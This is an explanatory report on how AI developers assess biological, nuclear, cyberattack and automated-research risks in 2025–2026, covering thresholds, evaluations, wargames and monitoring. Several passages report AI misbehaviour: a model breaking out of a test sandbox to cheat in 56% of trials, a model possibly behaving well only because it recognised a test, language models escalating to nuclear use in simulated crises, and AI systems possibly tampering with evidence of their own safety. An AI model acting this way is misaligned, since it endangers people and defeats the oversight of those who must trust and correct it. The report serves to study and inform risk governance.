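*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argues that companies rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to weapons development. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed for a bomb. Brent and McKelvey worry that assessments based on this barrier and on poor benchmarks create a false sense of security.

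The laboratory trial gives them some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. The trial gives much less support to the idea that AI had already made the whole process easy, since about 19 in 20 people with AI failed to complete the core tasks. Experts and superforecasters surveyed for a companion study had wrongly predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish.

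### Anthropic's assessment in August 2026

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible. It treated its best models as having reached the lower threshold, which covers help with existing weapons, but not the higher one, which covers help with new weapons. In the system card for Mythos 5, it had called the conclusion about the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and written that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

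The higher threshold, as reworded in May 2026, requires a model to replace scarce experts. The Next Web notes that the Risk Report accepts that Anthropic's models may provide significant help but finds that they don't meet the new definition. The rewording may explain this finding, though the models might not have met the old definition either, because it set a higher bar for the harm. Mowshowitz considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. A team that already has most of the necessary skills might need help with a single obstacle.

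Anthropic also did something that its threshold does not require, and estimated how likely a catastrophe is. As Mowshowitz describes the estimate, the company considers well-resourced groups that might try to design an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon and multiplies three probabilities:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A given group makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
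| Somebody uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

Mowshowitz reports overall figures ten times higher, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups. If the weapon killed 15 million people, roughly the toll of COVID-19 in its first two years, expected deaths would range from 75 to 30,000 a year. Anthropic thinks the damage could be at least ten times that of COVID-19, though it considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible.

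Mowshowitz thinks several of these probabilities are too low. States have often tried to build terrible weapons when they thought they could succeed, and laboratories have had accidents. The chance of success also depends on how much AI helps, so it should rise as models improve. These are good objections, and critics can make them only because Anthropic published the separate steps. The top of the range is also 400 times the bottom.

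Models may now be capable enough to add to the risk of biological weapons, so that risk depends heavily on whether the safeguards are on. In the contractor incident, about 50,000 people could use Claude without the biological filters, and many of the vendors that employed them lacked screening that could stop even an unsophisticated attacker. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious chats for review.

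After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the testers' conversations, and found no clear misuse. The Next Web also reports that a few contractors separately obtained unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks while it had no biological filters. Anthropic thinks the contractor gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it now thinks other gaps are more likely to exist than it did before.

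Some evidence suggests that people would use such gaps. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful, according to WDBO (2026), an American radio station. Such attempts show that some people want this help, but not that anyone came close to making a weapon.

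### GPT-6.2 and its outside test

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and rated both High in biology and chemistry, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI first applied that rating sixteen months earlier, as a precaution, to ChatGPT Agent, although its models have improved a great deal since.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct jump in ability. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate classifiers that can block them. The report's more important finding was that an early version, tested with the classifiers off, rarely refused requests for help getting past the screening that stops people from ordering dangerous DNA. OpenAI then supplied a new version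 that refused every such request. The model had always refused them when the classifiers were on.

OpenAI has also started to test more of the research process. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one exercise in which the model tries to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, and another in which it tries to carry out laboratory work by itself in a simulation, using harmless organisms. If models can direct automated laboratories, a novice's lack of laboratory skill will matter much less, and the 2025 trial will become a poor guide to the danger.

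### Is biology simply the easiest risk to measure?

One objection to this focus is that companies chose biology because they could test for it, though other dangers may be larger. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and specialists both gave engineered pathogens a lower chance of killing a tenth of humanity than either nuclear weapons or AI. OpenAI also sets thresholds only for measurable risks, which openly favours dangers that can be tested for.

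Biosecurity specialists can reply that a framework should focus on what AI adds to a danger, and that a chatbot could help a novice biologist more than it could help a bomb-maker. The harm would also be hard to contain. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic calculates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A danger that large would deserve attention even if another were larger.

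Cyberattack was not the first risk to trigger stronger safeguards, even though it is much easier to measure than biology. A tester can give a model a computer to break into and see whether it succeeds. Anthropic's policy no longer has even an ongoing assessment for cyberattack. This counts against the objection that ease of measurement decided everything. The companies must have given considerable weight to how severe a pandemic would be and how little anyone could do to stop it.

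Ease of measurement probably had more influence on what the companies test within biology. They can give a new model hundreds of exam questions in a day, but the laboratory trial took eight weeks and another six months to reach publication. So they rely on exams, even though the trial suggests that exam scores are a poor guide to what a novice can do. Brent and McKelvey fear that weak tests make the danger look smaller than it is, while the trial's main result suggests that exams can also make it look larger. Either way, the companies need better evidence about biology, which they would not get by moving the effort to another risk.

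The objection is most convincing for risks that have no threshold. OpenAI dropped its threshold for nuclear weapons when it couldn't properly study how its models might help with them. Three months later, it added safeguards against biological weapons, which still had a threshold, even though it couldn't tell whether ChatGPT Agent would help a novice make one.

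## Nuclear weapons: classified evidence, physical barriers and crisis decisions

AI could increase nuclear danger by helping someone build a bomb or by making war more likely between states that already have nuclear weapons. Safety frameworks address at most the first of these risks. The second could do far more harm. One terrorist bomb might destroy much of a city, while a war between nuclear powers could kill hundreds of millions of people, although RAND concluded that it would probably leave survivors.

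### Why OpenAI has no nuclear tier

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 sets no higher tier for nuclear weapons. It expands on the two reasons the company gave in 2025, secrecy and physical obstacles. Building a working weapon takes a great deal of knowledge, which governments keep secret, as well as specialised equipment and fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction). The law restricts both the information and the equipment, so OpenAI thinks a full study needs a classified setting. The company plans to ask national security officials how best to assess the risk.

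The physical barriers are a reason to think the risk from terrorists is small. They matter less to a government that already has reactors and engineers. Anthropic's old threshold for state weapons programmes would have covered that case.

Secrecy is only a reason to think the risk is unknown, because a company that doesn't know the right answers can't tell whether its model has given one. But the government does know them and could do the testing itself, an arrangement Anthropic has tried.

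### Anthropic's work with the nuclear weapons agency

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads. For a year, NNSA staff tested Claude models in a secure environment by trying to get dangerous information out of them. Anthropic's announcement gave no results from these tests, so outsiders can't tell how much help the models could provide.

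The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list in a form it could legally share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations into the two groups.

Anthropic had to test the classifier without seeing the NNSA's secrets or sharing users' conversations with the NNSA. It therefore wrote artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA confirmed which ones the classifier should flag. In preliminary tests in 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

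Those figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the share of harmful prompts is the overall error rate divided by the miss rate:

(1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) = 0.73

In a set of 300, that leaves only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags up to 4% of harmless conversations could plausibly flag none of those 80. Even a small false-positive rate matters in real use, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. If 100,000 people asked innocent questions about nuclear topics and 100 asked dangerous ones, a 1% false-positive rate would produce 1,000 false alarms, compared with about 95 correct flags.

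Anthropic got false alarms when it ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

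Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, considers the exercise security theatre. Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a fair objection to any claim that the classifier has stopped anyone from building a bomb. But a model might still help a state's engineers by explaining public science or finding mistakes in their work, and AI developers worry about the same kind of help in biology. The NNSA's unpublished tests may show whether Claude can do this, but the classifier's scores can't, because they measure how well it recognises a worrying question, not how useful Claude's answer would be.

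The project weakens OpenAI's argument from secrecy because it showed that a government can test a company's model in a classified setting without giving the company any secrets. The NNSA could simply report whether a model had passed, and a company could base a threshold on that. Anthropic no longer has a nuclear threshold, so its policy doesn't tie any safeguard to such test results. Anthropic offered to share its method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

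### Twenty-one simulated crises

Much of the recent evidence on how AI might behave in a nuclear crisis comes from games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

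On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own move and then chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Each option also had a number hidden from the models, and Payne counted options numbered 450 or above as tactical nuclear use.

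| Level reached at least once | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | Either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% of games | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Strategic threat (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |

The 95% figure that made headlines refers to the 20 of 21 games in which at least one side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side did. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time, but Payne was counting games, and a single move was enough for a long game to count. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the same percentage for a different measure, the share of games in which both sides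 at least signalled.

Some of the 20 games may not have included a nuclear strike, because two of the options above 450 are threats, one to destroy major cities and the other a final warning. Payne reports three cases in which a side made a strategic threat in a crisis that had not gone nuclear, so as few as 17 games, or 81%, could have included an actual strike.

A rule that simulated accidents also raised the figures. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even just a signal, the game had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an option one to three steps more severe, and never with a milder one. Models reached full strategic war three times. Two of those were accidents after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. The third time, Gemini chose it deliberately, in a scenario where both players were told that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation".

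Other results are harder to attribute to the counting. None of the models ever chose one of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves, and more often held firm or escalated. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suspects that its training made it reluctant to escalate, but that impending defeat could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that the deadline may not explain the whole difference, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios.

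### Why the games are not forecasts

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that games between language models provide evidence about the models, but very little about how a war between people would go. Both study nuclear escalation using wargames with human players, and much of the value of these games comes from learning afterwards why the players made their choices. They also think the models' training data easily explains their aggression. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, but express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't enter the training data.

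*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, agrees that the King's games offer limited insight into real escalation. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recalls Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame in which human players fought a simulated nuclear war that left the world in ruins. The game shocked participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control a nuclear war once it began. It was useful because it exposed a bad assumption, which did not require treating it as a prediction.

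Payne's games can be useful in the same way, because they undermine the assumption that a model that seems cautious in one test will stay cautious when the question changes. Other studies also undermine it. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a non-nuclear dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, and escalation fell sharply when it emphasised law and self-determination. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. Launching was always the winning move, so a model that chose it may simply have been playing well. Even so, the refusals are weak evidence of what those models would recommend if an officer asked less directly.

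A model's recommendation may depend on how a frightened person words the question. How dangerous this is depends on whether anyone with influence over nuclear weapons asks a model for advice.

### Advice to leaders

Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but is concerned that militaries already use AI to inform human strategists and will do so more as it improves. The US military used Claude during its raid on Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and xAI has agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems.

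*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an American plan to connect all the armed services in one network, in which AI sorts information and helps commanders decide what to do. One of the plan's five priorities is to link this network with nuclear command systems. AI could then influence what a president's advisers believe is happening, even if it had no part in a launch.

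AI Frontiers replies that no political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, or blindly follow its advice. Militaries also have less use for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war, because nuclear targets are usually large and planners choose most of them in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

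This is a convincing argument that a state won't let AI launch its weapons, but it is less convincing about AI's role in advice. A president who distrusts AI may still rely on a briefing that someone prepared with it, perhaps without knowing. Nobody outside government can say how often this happens because, as the European Leadership Network points out, the systems are classified.

### Early warning and time to think

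Nuclear-armed states watch for incoming missiles with satellites and radar, and militaries often name early warning as a promising use of AI. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI, warn that any AI system can fail unexpectedly or be tricked by an enemy. They think AI combined with nuclear weapons is much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than swarms of armed drones, which are still too expensive to compete with existing weapons of mass destruction. Engineers also can't train a warning system on real nuclear wars, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought one.

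Better technology might still make warning systems safer by reducing false alarms. Suppose that on any given day the chance of a real attack is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm is one in 10,000. The system would give a false alarm about once every 27 years, and any given alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to about 9%, so most alarms would still be false. But officers who had never seen a false alarm might be much more likely to believe one.

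Leaders might also have less time for doubts. According to AI Frontiers, they have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. New hypersonic weapons, which use AI to help them steer around sensors, could cut this to less than ten minutes. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later dropped them. Leaders with only a few minutes couldn't reconsider like this. The shorter warning comes from the missile's whole design, though, and AI is only part of that.

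### Finding the other side's weapons

Nuclear deterrence works because a state considering a first strike expects its victim to strike back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI could weaken that expectation. AI could help analysts locate missiles and submarines from intelligence data, and autonomous weapons could quickly knock out the systems the victim would use to order a response.

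*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for how valuable victory must be before a first strike is worth the risk:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance of destroying the other side's weapons before it can use them, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the loss the attacker takes from attacking at all. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, in any unit, victory must be worth 100,000 when the chance of success is 1%. The required value falls to 1,020 at 50% and to about 122 at 90%. So technology that makes a strike more likely to succeed can make attacking far more attractive, even though nuclear weapons remain just as destructive.

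If an attacker had a 90% chance of finding each of ten submarines, and those chances were independent, it would have only about a 35% chance of finding all ten. A single surviving submarine could do terrible damage. In practice, it is very hard to get near a 90% chance of finding each one, and AI could also help the defender hide them. According to AI Frontiers, China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700.

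But leaders act on what they believe about their own weapons. *Against racing to AGI* argues that states that fear losing their arsenals will keep them closer to immediate launch and take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. A rumour about an enemy's AI could prompt a government to do this, and so lead to war, even if the enemy couldn't find a single submarine.

### Fear of a rival's lead

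A state might also attack to stop a rival from developing much more powerful AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race to build AI as capable as people in every field, in which the winner permanently dominates everyone else. In this model, waiting gives the losing side no protection, whereas in the nuclear standoff a state that waits stays safe as long as it can retaliate.

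AI Frontiers reports that policymakers tend to treat falling behind in AI as total defeat, although countries with weaker forces have often held their own. Germany launched 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 while Britain launched 29, and the German navy still fought the British to a draw in 1916. AI is also harder to count than ships, so rumours of a rival's lead are difficult to disprove. During the Cold War, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more bombers and missiles than the United States, and AI Frontiers argues that these beliefs contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

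The case for a pre-emptive war depends on the assumption that the winner of the AI race would dominate completely. A country with nuclear weapons could still threaten a more advanced rival, unless the rival's AI could disable those weapons. Until then, attacking a nuclear-armed leader in AI would risk the destruction the attacker hoped to avoid. Fear of a rival's dominance may be more likely to cause war indirectly, by making both sides more suspicious in a crisis over something else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the superpowers spent decades developing ways to manage nuclear danger, but nobody has an equivalent for AI more advanced than people.

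### Who could answer for the risk

Of the nuclear risks, developers could do the most about the advice their models give in a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) varies whether a crisis threatens a state's existence and which nuclear options are available, and measures how models' choices change. A developer could run similar tests on every new model and limit how far its advice may shift when only the wording changes. The results wouldn't show how likely war is, but developers already accept this limitation in biology, where a model's exam scores don't show how likely an attack is.

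Usage policies, the rules customers must accept, mainly apply to building weapons. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic barred customers from using their models to develop nuclear weapons. Such a rule doesn't stop an analyst from asking a model to interpret troop movements. A developer may also have trouble enforcing its rules on a government that uses the model in classified systems. Axios reports that the use of Claude in the Maduro raid led to a standoff between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

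A developer has nothing comparable to test when the risk comes from fear of a rival's lead, even though its own progress may cause that fear. Anthropic comes closest to covering this risk with its threshold for automated research, which mentions a rapid shift in the balance of power.

Only the military customer knows what its officers ask a model and what they do with the answers, so the customer would have to check for bad advice in real use. The US government has mixed interests here. Anthropic also supplies Claude to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and about 3,200 of the laboratory's scientists and staff took part in events showing what the model could do. The NNSA, which oversees the laboratory and helped Anthropic look for nuclear dangers, has strong reasons to stop others from getting a bomb but less reason to limit its own government's use of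 AI.

States have so far focused on who makes the final decision. According to AI Frontiers, an American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). No written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

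The November understanding is broader than the 2024 one because it covers all military decisions, not only nuclear launches. It would rule out a machine that fires by itself, which, according to AI Frontiers, no leader would want anyway. It does not limit what information AI may give the person deciding or set a minimum time for the decision, so a president who launched a nuclear attack after a false warning from an AI system would still have complied with it.

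## Two thresholds reached in late 2026: cyberattack at OpenAI and automated research at Anthropic

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI concluded that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It was the first model to receive the company's highest rating. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, the only one of its four thresholds that can require it to delay development. Each company had reached its strictest threshold in a field where the other is more lenient. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack, and OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement requires only better security.

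### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI rates a model High for cyberattack if the model removes existing bottlenecks to hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI had been releasing models at that level since February 2026. It rates a model Critical if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can, without human help, find zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) of every level of severity in many important and well-protected systems, and write working attacks that use them. The second is that the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

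On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and began tightening security as a precaution. Three and a half weeks later OpenAI had enough evidence to decide whether it had.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for flaws that are already public. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google Chrome. Astra took control far more often than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote much less text to do it. It also found and used two undisclosed flaws that were not part of the test.

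Experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system with strong protections. In the browser, it combined several previously unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to take full control.

OpenAI's testers saw the model break in, which is much more direct evidence than the companies have for biological weapons, where they have to infer danger from exam scores. But the published account doesn't quite match the definition. It describes one browser and one operating system rather than "many" critical systems, and it doesn't make clear how much the experts helped. OpenAI may have further evidence that it can't publish without pointing attackers to unfixed flaws.

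### How OpenAI could still release it

Although a Critical rating calls for a halt on development, OpenAI's pause in August was only partial, and some of it had a different cause. After a security breach that summer involving another unreleased model, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models for two weeks. From 7 August it stopped the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, but let the rest continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that a significant number of jobs were still waiting and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold.

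OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. It was still holding back some smaller experiments. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and that it could therefore release the model.

This was consistent with the framework, under which the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI tested the model against its own standard and decided that it had passed. The company promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations on testing, but kept the decision for itself. The rule still had some effect, as OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research, more than any company has reported from a biological threshold.

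OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra launching attacks on its own. Misuse is a danger mainly once outsiders have access, but a model can act harmfully during training, so some safeguards had to be in place long before release.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests. In a test of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one of ten would succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone. The company also runs separate classifiers and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. It planned to give access to the most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, and later to people who defend computer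 systems.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would launch attacks on its own initiative. It gave Astra very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where it could cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, unless Astra behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

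OpenAI therefore also monitors the model as it works. Detectors inspect its internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI had not been running it on the model involved in the summer's breach, because the company had underestimated what that model could do, according to Constantin. A rule that switches on safeguards at a given level of ability has the same weakness, because the safeguards don't start until the company notices that the model has reached that level.

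### From a 9-fold gain to an 81-fold gain

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because faster progress in AI could soon speed up all the others. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company meets the threshold in either of two ways:

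1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
2. AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably have to do with automation.

The second way has four conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. And the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

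Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. In a normal year, a developer might use three times as much computing power as the year before and also find methods that get three times as much out of it, for a 9-fold gain. At double the rate, the developer makes two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not the 18-fold gain that would come from doubling the yearly figure.

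Anthropic warns that this is not the same as making its researchers twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the difference is so large because AI speeds up the search for better methods but doesn't make a company's supply of chips grow faster. In Anthropic's example, computing power would still grow 3-fold, so better methods would have to supply the other 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of discoveries (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

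Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally:

pace of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments follows its earlier trend, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner and the remaining ones take more work. Staff at Anthropic informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

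The agreement between those two numbers offers only limited reassurance, because Cotra's answer depends on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) made the second point in May in its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

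### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then studied the question from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers, examined internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

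METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic calls its version the AECI.

| METR's estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
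| The same data, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier speed-up was understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest to score, so progress on messier work could be slower.

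METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

The choice of baseline matters too, because AI progress had already accelerated once. Epoch AI, whose index was the basis for Anthropic's, found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason step by step. A new technique can therefore nearly double the rate of progress without AI doing the research, so Anthropic is right to require a plausible link to automation. The earlier acceleration also makes METR's result more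 striking. METR's baseline begins at about that time, so it found a near doubling of a rate that was already high.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that it had left information out. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

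Even so, the findings changed the minds of some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.) Mowshowitz also points out that people looking only at released models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The case for acceleration is much stronger when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

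METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of private figures. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, and nobody can measure AI progress that finely. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

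### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic made its announcement in a legal filing for its planned sale of shares. In the first version, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it reported that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold.

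*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that these statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Acting on expectations also makes sense because benchmark results are lagging indicators, as are parts of OpenAI's and Google's research levels.

The drawback is that outsiders have even less to check when a decision depends on forecasts instead of past progress, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models. It has not disclosed which models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Four days earlier, Cotra had written, using only METR's public findings, that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

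Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to several kinds of work:

- ambitious and possibly unconventional research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems
- systematic checks of its models' alignment, including tests of whether the checks themselves work
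- an internal team that finds more ways past its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look
- published risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent outside expert

Anthropic warns in the filing that as models do more of its research, people may no longer be able to follow how that research works. The logs address this danger, but all five items concern study, monitoring and disclosure, and none sets a maximum speed. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it has not committed to following alone, go further. One is that developers should allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence of their own safety.

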